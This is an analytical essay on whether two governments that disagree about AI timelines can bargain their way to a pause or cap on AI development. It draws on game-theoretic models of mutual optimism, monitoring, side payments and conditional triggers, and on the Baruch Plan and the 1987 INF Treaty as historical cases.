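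Because monitoring is costly, states can also fail to reach a deal because they agree about who would win. If both had short timelines and expected the leader to win most of the control, the follower would gain less from cooperating, so it would pay for less monitoring and be more tempted to cheat. In Gan's game, the agreement can hold until month 18.9 when the leader's share is 50 percent, but only until month 10.8 at 55 percent and month 2.9 at 60 percent. At 65 percent, under the same formulas, it cannot hold at all.

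### Does willingness to race reveal anything?

The arithmetic doesn't explain how two rational governments could both be so confident. Fey and Ramsay (2007) argue in *Mutual Optimism and War* that if their confidence comes from private information, it should disappear before they fight.

They illustrate this with a dice game. Alice and Bob each roll a die and see only their own result. If both agree, they bet on who has the higher number, and each pays a small fee to play. Alice might think that any roll of 4 or more is worth a bet. Bob would think so too, so if he agrees to bet, he must have at least a 4. Alice can then at best tie with a 4, so she should bet only with a 5 or a 6. Bob reasons the same way, which means a 5 can at best tie too. That leaves only a 6, but if both bet only with a 6, they always tie and lose the fee, so they never bet.

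The theorem applies the same reasoning to war. Take all the situations in which both countries choose to fight. In each of them, each country must expect its chance of winning to be at least its share of a settlement plus the cost of fighting. Average this over all those situations, using the prior that the countries share, and add the two countries together. The chances of winning sum to one, and so do the shares of the settlement, which gives

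1 ≥ 1 + expected costs of war

Because war is costly, two countries cannot both expect to do better without a deal. A country that saw its rival ready to fight would conclude that it had overestimated its own strength or underestimated the rival's, and it would settle.

As in Aumann's theorem, the last step needs a common prior. Without one, the two sides' estimates of their own chances of winning can sum to more than one. Fey and Ramsay extend their result to some pairs of different priors, but not all. They prove that any model with different priors is equivalent to one with a common prior in which the players process information imperfectly. In the equivalent model, war remains impossible if the players merely ignore some news, provided they never rule out the truth and their mistakes have a certain regular structure. Fey and Ramsay concede that war may be an equilibrium for other pairs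 of priors.

The dice game shows why. Suppose Alice is convinced her die is loaded in her favor, Bob is convinced his die is loaded in his favor, and each knows what the other thinks. Both would want to bet before looking at a die, and neither would learn anything from the other's eagerness. A and B are in this position if their timelines differ because they have different priors.

Smith and Stam (2004), in *Bargaining and the Nature of War*, build their theory on such disagreements. In their model, states bargain during a war in which chance shifts the advantage back and forth. They find that later disputes are less likely to turn violent after a long war than after a short one. If fighting breaks out again, it tends to be shorter when the previous war was longer and costlier. A natural explanation is that both sides learn more about their relative strength from a long war.

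States can stop a war once they have learned who is stronger. An AI race would also produce evidence about whose timelines are right, but it might come too late for a deal, because the evidence that proved A right could be the arrival of transformative AI itself.

### Can one side impose peace?

Fey and Ramsay also assume that either country can bring about a negotiated settlement even if the other wants to fight. Slantchev and Tarar objected in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011) that this assumption, not anything about optimism, rules out war.

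In one example of Fey and Ramsay's game, war is worth 0.25 to each country, and the settlement gives 0.8 to the first and 0.2 to the second. Neither country has private information. The second would rather fight, but war doesn't occur because the first can choose to negotiate, and the second then has to take its 0.2. Slantchev and Tarar argue that a settlement should have to give each side at least what it expects from fighting.

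Fey and Ramsay deliberately assumed that neither country can start a war by itself, to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war. They argue that if one country could, its optimism alone would be enough to cause a war, and it would be unclear what was mutual about the explanation.

For AI, Slantchev and Tarar's version seems closer to the truth. Alice can avoid a bet by declining it, but A can't avoid a race that way, because B can keep developing AI whatever A does. A can get a pause only by offering terms that B prefers to racing. So a single confident state can prevent a pause if the other can't offer such terms.

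Slantchev and Tarar describe how mutual optimism can lead to war when one country doesn't know how strong its rival is. The country makes a final offer to the rival, which may be strong or weak. Suppose that a strong rival would win a war 75 percent of the time and a weak one 25 percent, and that each side would lose 10 percent of the value of the disputed prize by fighting. A strong rival then accepts nothing below 65 percent of the prize, while a weak one accepts 15 percent. The first country does better with the low offer if it thinks the rival is less than 71 percent likely to be strong. War follows if it makes that offer to a strong rival, which is the case where both sides are optimistic.

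Fey and Ramsay answer that after the refusal, the first country knows its rival is strong and would want to improve its offer, and only the rules of the game stop it from doing so. Slantchev and Tarar reply that if the first country could always reopen the talks to prevent a war, it would never need to offer anything acceptable in the first place. They add that if the rival could have any of more than two levels of strength, the first country may still be optimistic after one refusal.

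### What is left when beliefs are public

Most of this dispute concerns private information, so much of it no longer applies if A and B have already told each other their timelines and the reasons for them. B would then learn nothing new from A's readiness to race, so the two states' beliefs wouldn't converge in the way Fey and Ramsay argue. A also wouldn't make too low an offer by mistake, since it would know the least that B would accept.

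Fearon's inequality still applies, as does Slantchev and Tarar's requirement that each side prefer the settlement given its own beliefs. But bargaining can fail for a different reason. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a range of acceptable settlements always exists, and optimistic states miss it by taking risks. When states openly disagree about timelines, there may be no such range.

Real governments would still keep secrets. If A turned down a pause on generous terms, B might suspect that A's laboratories had found something that made an early arrival of AI more likely, and shorten its own timeline. A would also have a reason to create that impression, because a follower that thinks AI is close expects to lose and will settle for less. B, in turn, would want A to think AI is further off. Slantchev and Tarar point out that strong states have trouble proving their strength in a crisis, because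 weak states would like to make the same claims. A leader that sincerely believed in a short timeline would have the same trouble proving that it did.

### Four kinds of race

Roussel and colleagues sort AI races by how the expected winner, the fear of losing control and uncertainty about the technology combine. Each of two states either races or pauses to put safety first. If the winner raced, there is a 15 percent chance that it loses control of its superintelligence, which harms both states. Depending on the size of that harm and of the leader's advantage, the states end up in one of four "worlds":

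| World | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Safe Harmony | Both pause |
| Trust | Both pause or both race, depending on what each expects of the other |
| Subversion | The leader pauses and the follower races |
| Preemption | Both race |

By the thresholds given earlier, two evenly matched states are in Preemption if the harm is less than 1.6 times the value of winning, in Trust if it is between 1.6 and 8.9 times, and in Safe Harmony above that. Now suppose one state has a clear lead and would win 88 percent of the time if both followed the same policy. By the model's formulas, both race if the harm is below about 1.4 times the value of winning, and both pause if it is above about 3.6 times. In between, the leader pauses because it expects to win anyway, and the follower races because cutting corners is its best hope of getting ahead.

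In this model, a state that expects to win is more willing to pause, because it can still win while pausing and has little to gain from taking risks. If each state used its own estimate of the odds, B's long timeline would therefore make B more willing to pause. As a follower with a 42 percent chance of winning, B would match a pause by A if it put the harm at 2.0 or more. If B shared A's short timeline and gave itself only a 16 percent chance, it would match the pause only if it put the harm at 3.4 or more. Mutual optimism therefore closes the zone when a deal would settle who gets the prize, but can widen it when the deal only makes the contest slower and safer.

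Roussel and colleagues also find that uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence makes a pause more attractive. In their baseline, a state that races while an equal rival pauses raises its chance of winning from 50 to 82 percent. If the uncertainty doubles, racing raises it only to 68 percent, because a head start helps less when nobody knows how much work remains. For evenly matched states, the lower threshold falls from 1.6 to 0.8 and the higher one from 8.9 to 2.2, which means much milder fears are enough to support a pause.

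Both states admit this uncertainty, unlike two governments that are each sure of opposite timelines. But doubt would help A and B too. If each gave 30 percent weight to the other's timeline, their estimates of their own chances of winning in the five-year example would add up to 1.11 instead of 1.26.

It is harder to judge whether governments fear losing control enough. Roussel and colleagues argue that the fear is growing, and cite open letters from researchers, a poll in which 61 percent of Americans said that AI poses risks to humanity, and the Bletchley Declaration on AI safety, which 28 countries signed in 2023. This is good evidence of concern, but it doesn't show how any government weighs the harm of losing control against the value of winning, and the thresholds depend on that comparison.

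### What states learn about each other

*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) suggests that it can backfire when governments try to reduce their optimism by revealing how advanced their AI programs are. The paper models states that compete to deploy a powerful and dangerous military technology and can improve their chances of winning by neglecting safety. The states may know everyone's capabilities, only their own, or no one's.

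In this model, races are usually more dangerous when they are more *decisive*, meaning that a small lead in performance greatly raises the chance of winning. This fits Roussel and colleagues' result, since uncertainty about the technology makes a small lead less decisive.

When states reveal their capabilities and learn that one is far ahead, they compete less, because the follower has little hope of catching up and the leader has little need to take risks. But they compete harder and take less care over safety if they learn that they are close.

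Openness about capabilities also can't remove the optimism that comes from timelines, because A and B already agreed on the size of the gap when their estimates of their own chances added up to 1.26. Openness could change how much the timelines matter, though. If joint tests showed that B was one year from catching up instead of five, the sum would fall to 1.09, and a deal to divide the prize would be easier to reach. But A and B would also learn that they were nearly level, which is when Emery-Xu and colleagues expect states to take the greatest risks.

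## Can waiting, side payments or conditional terms bring a deal back?

When no terms suit both A and B today, they could postpone the talks until next year, A could pay B to agree, or they could sign obligations that take effect only if AI reaches a stated level. The economist Muhamet Yildiz has studied how negotiators behave when they openly disagree about their prospects. Some of his results suggest that optimism is less harmful than the arithmetic of mutual optimism implies, but they rest on assumptions that only partly fit AI.

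### When both sides stay optimistic

Yildiz begins *Bargaining Without a Common Prior* with the usual argument that optimism causes delay. Two people have to divide a dollar that is worth $1 today, 70 cents tomorrow and nothing after that. Whoever makes the offer tomorrow can keep all 70 cents, because the other person would get nothing by refusing. If each is certain of making that offer, each expects 70 cents from waiting. Together they would need $1.40 to settle today, so they wait and lose 30 cents.

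Suppose they now have four days, the dollar loses 30 percent of its remaining value each day, and each person is certain of making every remaining offer. They would fail to agree on day three, because each would expect to take everything on day four. Both can foresee this on day two, so they know that refusing an offer then means waiting until day four, when the dollar will have lost about half its day-two value. Either of them would therefore accept 49 percent of what is left on day two, and whoever makes the offer would keep the other 51 percent. On day one, each expects to make the next day's offer and get 51 percent of the remaining 70 cents, or about 36 cents. A dollar is enough to give both of them that much, so they agree immediately.

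If both sides will still be optimistic tomorrow, neither will concede much then, so having a stronger bargaining position tomorrow is worth little. Yildiz proved in 2003 that if both sides stay optimistic for long enough and learn little along the way, they settle at once.

In that model, negotiators who never agree get nothing, but states that never agree can race. Yildiz points out that optimism about an outside option like this has a different effect. Suppose each negotiator is certain that walking out tomorrow will bring it 60 percent of the prize and the other side nothing, and that waiting a day shrinks the prize by 10 percent. Each then expects waiting to bring it 54 percent of today's prize. Together they expect 108 percent, so they can't agree today, however long the talks could last. The other side's stubbornness no longer matters, because neither needs the other's consent to walk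 out. A and B are in this position if they are optimistic about the race itself.

The more hopeful result still applies if A and B both prefer some pause to racing and disagree only about who will have the stronger bargaining position in next year's talks. That disagreement alone would be a poor explanation for a long deadlock.

### Waiting for events to persuade the other side

Negotiators who expect to learn have a better reason to wait. *Waiting to Persuade* (Yildiz 2004) analyzes a model in which chance decides who makes the offer in each round, and both sides use the record so far to predict who will make later offers. A negotiator who expects to have the stronger bargaining position also expects the record to show it, and so expects the other side to come to agree.

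Suppose each side expects to make 80 percent of the offers, so that their estimates add up to 160 percent. Each holds this belief about as firmly as if it came from ten earlier rounds, and each round of delay shrinks the prize by 1 percent. By the model's formulas, they settle after 11 rounds and lose about 10 percent of the prize. Both know from the start when they will settle, but they can't settle sooner because each expects better terms by waiting until then.

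Their estimates still add up to 129 percent when they settle. Their optimism would take 584 rounds to become too small to cause any delay. They stop waiting because new rounds barely change either side's estimate, so what each side hopes to gain by persuading the other no longer outweighs what it loses by waiting another round. Firmer beliefs can therefore speed up a deal. If each side's estimate came from 100 earlier rounds instead of ten, the estimates would still add up to 160 percent at the start, but the two sides would settle immediately.

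In his later review, Yildiz corrects the bounds on the settlement date and finds that the parties can lose about 17 percent of the prize through this kind of waiting. He also describes Watanabe's study of malpractice suits in Florida. Watanabe estimated that plaintiffs initially put their chance of winning at 96 percent on average, while defendants put it at 30 percent. The true figure was about 50 percent. A model with optimism and learning reproduced the pattern of delays between filing and settlement, which averaged nearly two years.

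A and B have similar reasons to hold out. A expects the next few years to prove that AI is close, and B expects them to pass quietly. But quiet years are weak evidence. Suppose the world is either fast, with a median of three years until transformative AI, or slow, with a median of twenty. A is 80 percent confident that the world is fast, and B is 10 percent confident. Three years without transformative AI would lower A's confidence only to 69 percent. Reaching even odds would take about seven such years, and at the start A sees a 69 percent chance that transformative AI will arrive within that time. Other evidence might persuade one of them sooner, but A can't rely on that.

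*Pretrial Negotiations Under Optimism* (Vasserman and Yildiz, 2018) models this kind of evidence more closely. A single decisive piece of evidence may surface before a trial, and the parties settle as soon as it does. Until then, they compare the cost of waiting another day with the advantage that both hope to get from the evidence. Suppose they would settle for $1 million after damning evidence, their estimates of the chance that the evidence will be damning differ by 36 percentage points, and it has a 1 percent chance of surfacing each day. Waiting another day then looks worth $3,600 to them in total, so they wait if their combined cost is lower than that. Very optimistic parties settle only if the evidence appears, and otherwise they go to trial.

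In a lawsuit, the parties still have something to settle after the evidence appears. But the decisive evidence about timelines could be the arrival of transformative AI itself, and by then A and B could no longer pause before reaching it. Vasserman and Yildiz also illustrate why courts should schedule the main period of evidence-gathering early, since parties who expect a burst of evidence later will wait for it. A and B could likewise run joint tests of AI systems before the talks instead of promising them for later.

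Yildiz notes that a deadline has less effect on optimistic negotiators when they are unsure when it will fall. For an AI pause, the deadline is the arrival of transformative AI, which B thinks is probably two decades away. *Durability, Deadline, and Election Effects in Bargaining* adds that optimistic parties delay when they expect bargaining power to become more durable. If transformative AI could make a lead permanent, a state that expected to hold that lead would have a reason to bargain later.

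### Betting on the disagreement

People who disagree about the future can also bet on it. *Bargaining Over Risky Assets* (Yildiz 2002) gives an example in which two people each own an asset. The first is certain that tomorrow's news will favor her asset, which will pay 16, while the other asset will pay 9 or nothing with equal chances. The second is certain of the reverse. Both dislike risk and value a payment of x at √x, so each expects a value of 4 from keeping their own asset.

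If they can only trade shares in the assets, they don't agree today, because the second person expects 4.24 from making tomorrow's offer, and no sale today can give him that much and leave her with 4. If they can instead sign a contract that gives both assets to whoever turns out to be right, each expects 4.5 and is happy to sign immediately.

Yildiz proves that immediate agreement is always an equilibrium if the parties can share every risk and bet on everything they disagree about. Waiting removes the chance to bet, because nobody will take the losing side once the result is known. He concludes that earlier theories in which optimism caused delay had implicitly ruled out such bets.

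The cap with expensive verification was worth +6.4 to A and −1.8 to B. To rescue the deal, A could pay B 1.8 today, or they could make a bet in which A pays B a little over 0.15 a year until transformative AI arrives. At a discount rate of 5 percent, B would value those payments at 1.8, because it expects them to continue for decades. The disagreement about timelines that made B reluctant also lowers A's expected cost to about 0.5, because A expects to stop paying much sooner.

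The bet works best if A loses, because then transformative AI hasn't arrived and ordinary money and courts still function. If A wins, it may find that money has lost much of its value or that B can no longer be made to pay. Both parties also need to be able to tell who won. Under a cap, development continues and the world finds out when AI reaches the limit. A pause stops development, so nobody would learn whether transformative AI would have arrived during those five years, and A and B couldn't settle a bet on it.

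### What a state with a short timeline could offer

A deal on the five-year pause requires B to receive 37 percent of what A spends. Whether B would receive that much depends on the form of the payment. Governments would probably pay in chips, market access or security guarantees, and their AI timelines affect how much they value each of these.

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) discusses proposals to share AI resources and technology with states behind the frontier in return for their participation. Sharing might also appeal to leading states that want a larger share of the world market. But A would lose a lot by giving B chips, because A thinks they could decide a contest within a few years. B would value them mainly as commercial equipment. If A loses more than about 2.7 units for each unit B gains, including the strategic risk, chips can't make the pause acceptable to both.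 The chips would also help B catch up faster if it broke the agreement, so the agreement would need more monitoring.

Access to older models would strengthen B less. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) sketches a scenario in which China threatens war over American AI development and the two countries agree to slow it. In that scenario, China might also receive the previous generation of AI models or a share of the gains from American growth. A could also rent B computing time in monitored data centers and cut off access after a violation.

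A promised share of future AI wealth works particularly badly as a side payment when states disagree in this way. One unit due when transformative AI arrives is worth 0.82 to A today but only 0.41 to B. If A intends to keep the promise but B thinks there is only an even chance that A will, B values it at about 0.2. B then gains only a quarter of the value A gives up, which is too little to buy the pause. B has good reason to doubt the promise, since a state with sole control of transformative AI might not need anything from B or fear any penalty B could impose.

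Security guarantees have the same weakness. A's promise not to use superior AI against B matters most if A's timeline is right, but in that case B would be least able to enforce it. Trade concessions are probably the best side payment, because their value depends less on when AI arrives and because either side can withdraw them gradually. But B might still fear that A would restore its tariffs as soon as the pause had served its purpose.

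*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* suggests that the follower could also offer concessions to a leader that would otherwise refuse a treaty. A follower with a short timeline would have the strongest motive to do this, but its concessions would be dangerous if they widened the leader's advantage.

A payment at signing does nothing to deter cheating, but a deposit held by a third party could. Suppose A makes the deposit. B receives it if B completes the pause or A cheats, and A gets it back if B cheats. In Gan's game, the deal failed when A thought a race would add 30 percentage points of risk and B thought it would add six. With a deposit of 0.5 units, a third of A's gain from cooperating, the pause would require monitoring at 0.032 detections a month, and A would accept up to 0.037. The pause could then begin, but after about half a year the growth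 of computing power would make the necessary monitoring more than A would accept. This calculation assumes that both states value control of AI equally and that neither could intimidate the third party.

A might have to pay other states as well as B. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimates that a pact between the United States and China, without global enforcement, would probably hold for only a couple of years before another country caught up. It predicts that the two could use their influence to bring in nearly all other states. If they couldn't, each additional state with a long timeline might ask for compensation too.

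### Obligations that depend on an event

Conditional terms let two states sign a deal without agreeing on AI timelines. Suppose A and B promise a five-year halt if AI passes an agreed test within the next five years. B would lose 30 units from the halt. If B sees a 16 percent chance of AI passing in time, it expects to lose only about 4.8 units. A puts the chance at 69 percent, so it expects the halt to happen and values the protection accordingly. Both can sign without changing their forecasts because each thinks the halt will apply only if it makes sense.

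A and B do have to agree on the test. In his work on conditions for relaxing an AI limit, Finke distinguishes a condition's accuracy (how well it tracks the danger) from its verifiability. He rates a fixed time limit high on verifiability and low on accuracy, while progress in safety research is more accurate but harder to verify. Conditions for starting a restriction involve a similar trade-off. Inspectors can measure the computing power used in a training run, but better algorithms could make a smaller run just as dangerous. A condition that AI can automate AI research is closer to what A fears, but A and B might argue for months about whether it had been met.

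Developers would also have reasons to manipulate the condition. Finke expects companies to try to meet the wording of a condition for relaxing limits without regard to its purpose, and warns that someone who wanted to keep the limits could deliberately cause AI incidents. If a trigger would impose limits instead, companies would have reason to keep their measured results just below the threshold.

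Obligations that tighten in steps might be easier to accept than ones that take effect at a single threshold. Yildiz reports theoretical and experimental work by Andreoni and Madoff on lawsuits, in which optimistic parties were less likely to settle when verdicts were all-or-nothing than when awards were proportional to the strength of the case. Stepped obligations could similarly make less depend on one disputed test result.

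Even a clear condition won't work if other states can't tell when it has been met. A company may reach the threshold in its laboratory months before it releases anything, so inspectors would need the early access that B is reluctant to pay for.

The states then need time to act. In Gan's illustrative baseline, unrestrained developers take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. They take about 15 months to cover the first half of the capability scale and three months to cover the second, which carries three quarters of the danger. A test at the starting point would leave 18 months to stop, but a test at the halfway mark would leave only three, which is less time than many governments would need to confirm the result and order a shutdown. A therefore wants an early trigger. B might object that an early trigger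 could go off long before there was any real danger, so part of the dispute about timelines becomes a dispute about where to set the test.

### Short terms and the right to leave

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos argues that when governments are unsure how the benefits of an agreement will be divided, they limit how long it lasts and plan to renegotiate it. A short agreement suits A and B for a similar reason, since it limits how much each loses if the other's timeline is right. B would still refuse a one-year pause without compensation, but A would need to pay only a little over 2.6 to start one, and both could review the evidence after a year.

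The drawback is that everyone knows when the term ends. Finke notes that developers who expected no renewal would spend the last months preparing for a burst of development. Optimistic governments could also hold out for better terms at each renewal. Because the time to respond to a secret program shrinks as computing power grows, each renewal would need more monitoring than the last.

Withdrawal clauses reassure a state that fears being trapped in an agreement. Finke recommends allowing withdrawal after extraordinary events, with four months' notice, mainly in case a country outside the agreement starts to catch up. The fastest construction of a frontier data center so far took about four months, so a longer notice period could let the outsider overtake the signatories while they are still bound. Four months is short for a treaty, at the 28th percentile of the notice periods in 86 agreements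 that Koremenos and Nau analyzed.

A and B would need to include such a clause explicitly. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which Finke quotes, a state can leave because of a fundamental change of circumstances only if the parties didn't foresee the change and it meets other strict conditions. Two governments that had argued openly about timelines before signing could hardly claim later that they hadn't foreseen that advanced AI might arrive early or not arrive for twenty years.

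An easy exit helps B more than A. A wants the agreement to hold when powerful AI is close, which is when a state gains most by leaving. A notice period gives A some protection, because a departing state remains bound while its rival prepares to restart.

### Is a deal good because both sides want it?

Economists usually count unanimous support as a reason to favor a deal. The philosopher and economist Philippe Mongin argued that this reasoning can fail when people support the same choice because of incompatible beliefs, which he called *spurious unanimity*. Alice and Bob's bet on their loaded dice creates nothing and only moves money between them, minus a fee. A's annual payments to B are a bet of this kind, and each expects to come out ahead only because they disagree about the date.

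Itzhak Gilboa, Larry Samuelson and David Schmeidler proposed a stricter standard in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (2014). Everyone must prefer the deal given their own beliefs, and there must also be at least one belief under which they would all prefer it. Alice and Bob's bet fails this standard because no single belief about the dice would make both of them expect to win.

A pause can pass because it may reduce a danger that both states face. Suppose A pays B 20 units for the five-year pause. By their own beliefs, A gains 18.5 and B gains 5.9. If both instead believed that the chance of transformative AI arriving in those five years was p, their gains would be

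A's gain = 100p − 30 − 20

B's gain = 100p − 30 + 20

Both are positive if p is above 50 percent, so the deal isn't a pure bet. It passes the test but could still be a bad deal. If B's estimate of 16 percent is correct, B gains 5.9 but A loses 34.1.

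## Have governments that disagreed about a coming technology reached agreements?

Governments bargained over the atomic bomb in 1946, over missile defense in 1986, and over deep-seabed mining from the 1970s to 1994. Each time they had to guess when a technology would arrive, or how soon a rival would have it. The atomic talks failed. The missile talks collapsed, but a smaller treaty followed fourteen months later. The seabed talks produced a convention that the leading industrial states rejected, and then a revision that most of them accepted.

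### The Baruch Plan

In 1946 only the United States had atomic bombs, and it was uncertain when its monopoly would end. That June the financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan to control atomic energy to a United Nations commission of 12 states. Zaidi and Dafoe summarize its terms in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021). An international authority would run all atomic activities that could endanger world security, a survey of Soviet resources would come first, and no state could veto the punishment of a violator. The United States would dispose of its bombs only at a late stage. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted disarmament to come first. His proposal would have banned atomic weapons, destroyed existing ones within three months of the treaty taking force, and left punishment to each country's laws.

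*How Long Until Armageddon?*, by the historian Michael Gordin, shows that American guesses about when the Soviet Union would have an atomic bomb ranged from two years to never. The table combines some of his examples with figures from the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, Steury's *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (2005), and a memorandum by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who headed the American armed services.

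| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Time to a Soviet bomb | Implied date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vannevar Bush and James Conant, science advisers | September 1944 | 3–4 years | 1947–48 |
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | 6 years | 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, wartime head of the bomb project | November 1945 | 15–20 years | 1960–65 |
| Senator Arthur Vandenberg | December 1945 | 2 years | 1947 |
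| Joint Chiefs of Staff | early 1946 | 5–7 years with foreign equipment, 15–20 without | 1951–53 or 1961–66 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | 5 years | 1951 |
| US intelligence analysts | October 1946 | 4–7 years | 1950–53 |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949.

Groves had better access to secrets than almost anyone, but his estimate of when the Soviets would build a bomb was among the worst. He knew that an American-led trust had secretly gained control of 97 percent of the world's known uranium, and he thought little of Soviet industry. According to Gordin, the uranium shortage did slow the Soviet program. But Groves hadn't allowed for Stalin's willingness to force an impoverished economy to build the bomb anyway. The physicists knew less about the uranium supply but more about their Soviet colleagues. If Groves had told them about the trust,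 they might well have made longer, less accurate estimates.

Intelligence analysts also had evidence that should have shortened their forecast. Steury describes reports from a chemical plant at Bitterfeld in eastern Germany, which was sending the Soviet Union 30 tons of very pure calcium a month, while the United States produced three to five tons a year. Calcium of that purity had no use outside a nuclear program, and the shipments were enough to make up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. But prewar geological surveys indicated that the Soviet Union had far too little ore for that. The analysts trusted the surveys and concluded that the program was going badly. On August 24, 1949, five days before the Soviet test, they still gave mid-1953 as the most probable date for a Soviet bomb.

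Forecasts of how long the American atomic monopoly would last divided the officials who discussed postwar policy in the spring of 1945. Bush and Conant, who thought the Soviet Union could catch up within a few years, favored a free exchange of scientific information under an international body with inspectors. Groves expected the monopoly to last twenty years and to bring lasting military and diplomatic advantages. All three men served the same government and worried about the same rival, so their disagreement is decent evidence that timelines affect how valuable a deal seems.

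How much the United States would give up under a treaty depended on when the Soviet Union could build a bomb. In August 1946, Groves told Baruch's delegation that the stages of control would take at least five years even if they overlapped, according to the Department of State's *Notes of a Meeting* (1946). A treaty signed that year would therefore have disarmed the United States in 1951 at the earliest. If the Soviet Union needed until 1965 to build a bomb, the United States would be giving up about 14 years of monopoly, but if Bush and Conant were right, the monopoly would be over before the last stage began.

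Even so, people with very different forecasts could support the same plan. Bush, Conant and Groves signed the March 1946 letter that accompanied the *Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), on which Baruch based his proposal. They estimated that the first disclosures of information might shorten a rival's five-year bomb program by as much as a year, and seriously doubted that any country except Britain or Canada could manage a program that fast. They set no date for the United States to stop making bombs.

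The Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that the American lead would shrink, and wanted the United States to act before other nations had atomic weapons. But they also advised against hurrying, and wanted safeguards in place before anyone disclosed specialized technology. They worried most that inspectors could never be sure of catching a state that diverted material to bombs a little at a time, and wrote that "ninety-nine percent effectiveness is no guarantee." That objection would have remained even if they had expected other nations to get the bomb sooner.

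Zaidi and Dafoe find that American officials made policy largely in the belief that a Soviet bomb was many years away. Most didn't look more than about a decade ahead and weren't worried enough about an arms race. This probably made the delegation more willing to hold out. At the August meeting, Baruch's associate John Hancock ruled out any compromise on the plan's basic principles, and Groves said that the alternative to a unanimous report was nothing at all. If the Americans had expected a Soviet bomb sooner, they might have pushed for an early freeze on Soviet work, but they would hardly have agreed to give up their own bombs first.

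The disagreement about dates was also unlike the one between A and B, because the Soviet Union hid its progress. Stalin had ordered a crash program in August 1945, and his spies had worked inside the American project. Soviet leaders sometimes hinted at success, as when Foreign Minister Vyacheslav Molotov declared in November 1947 that the atomic secret had long ceased to be a secret. Gordin notes that such claims helped the Soviet Union whether or not they were true, since a country thought to have the bomb is less likely to be attacked preventively. The Americans therefore had no reason to believe them. The Americans expected to stay ahead and Stalin expected to catch up, but this mutual optimism rested mostly on hidden information.

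The best rival explanation is that Stalin wanted a bomb no matter what terms he was offered. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on Stalin's files, shows that he and Molotov followed the talks closely. They approved a call for international inspection after their American critics pointed out that the Soviet proposals didn't include it. But Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would never have given up his bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman wouldn't give up his either.

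The order of the stages was another obstacle. Under Baruch's plan, the United States could have learned where Soviet uranium and laboratories were and then walked away. Under Gromyko's, it would have disarmed before it knew whether the Soviet Union had complied. Zaidi and Dafoe call the failure "overdetermined", meaning that several causes were each enough to produce it. In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for a report containing Baruch's proposals. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked the proposals. If Gromyko was right about Stalin, even correct American forecasts of the 1949 Soviet bomb test would not have created a zone of possible agreement.

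### Reykjavik and the 1987 missile treaty

In a March 1983 speech, President Ronald Reagan announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a research program on weapons, some based in space, that would shoot down ballistic missiles in flight. He said in the speech that the work would take years, probably decades, and might not succeed before the end of the century.

The Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev proposed in January 1986 that all states abolish nuclear weapons by 2000. Many American officials treated the idea as propaganda, but Reagan welcomed it, according to the National Security Archive's *Soviet nuclear abolition proposal in January 1986 welcomed by Reagan* (2016). The two men nearly agreed on abolition when they met at Reykjavik that October.

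The last American offer appears in the National Security Archive's *Transcript of Gorbachev-Reagan Reykjavik Talks, Final Meeting* (1986). Under it, neither country would withdraw for ten years from the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972, which tightly restricted missile defenses. Both would continue the research, development and testing that the treaty allowed. They would halve their strategic weapons in the first five years and eliminate their remaining ballistic missiles in the next five, after which either could deploy defenses. Gorbachev accepted the ten years but wanted all work on missile defense confined to the laboratory until they ended. In a National Security Archive record of the talks, he suggests that the two sides could then review the situation and discuss what to do next.

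The American offer resembled a cap, because it restricted a system that nobody could deploy yet. If SDI needed more than ten years of work, Reagan gave up almost nothing by promising not to deploy it for ten years. Gorbachev's laboratory rule was closer to a pause. It would have stopped tests immediately and delayed the date when the system could work, so a long timeline did not make it easier for Reagan to accept.

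Reagan also thought the rule might end the program altogether. He believed Congress wouldn't fund SDI under such a limit, according to the Roy Rosenzweig Center for History and New Media. In his diary, quoted by the writer Christopher Klein, he complained that Gorbachev "wanted language that would have killed SDI." In talking points circulated two days after the summit, White House staff called SDI "our best hope of a safer world", according to the Department of State's *Editorial Note*. Reagan's advisers could believe this and still accept that the system was decades away.

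According to the Rosenzweig Center, the Soviets worried that successful tests in space could lead to offensive weapons there. Such weapons might have been ready long before a shield that could stop thousands of missiles. The two governments were therefore partly forecasting different things, and agreeing on when the shield would work would not have settled the dispute. Reagan offered to share the technology once it existed, but Gorbachev didn't believe the United States would.

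Soviet views then changed quickly. Some Soviet scientists had argued for years that cheap countermeasures, such as decoys and extra warheads, could defeat a missile shield. The physicist Andrei Sakharov, just back from internal exile, made a similar case publicly in Moscow in February 1987 and urged the government to stop making arms cuts depend on SDI. Two weeks later, Gorbachev offered a separate deal on medium-range missiles. That April, a panel of the American Physical Society concluded that scientists would need a decade or more of research just to find out whether laser and particle-beam weapons could defend against missiles.

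On December 8, 1987, Reagan and Gorbachev signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty. It eliminated both countries' ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers and placed no limit on the Strategic Defense Initiative.

It is tempting to conclude that the Soviet government signed because it had come to see SDI as remote or easy to beat. An illustrative calculation shows how this could work. Suppose a deal to cut missiles is worth 20 units to the Soviet Union, but having fewer missiles would leave it 100 units worse off if an effective American defense appeared within ten years. With p as the chance of that happening,

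value of the deal without a limit on SDI = 20 − 100p

The Soviet Union would sign without the limit if it thought p was below 20 percent, and insist on the limit if it thought p was higher.

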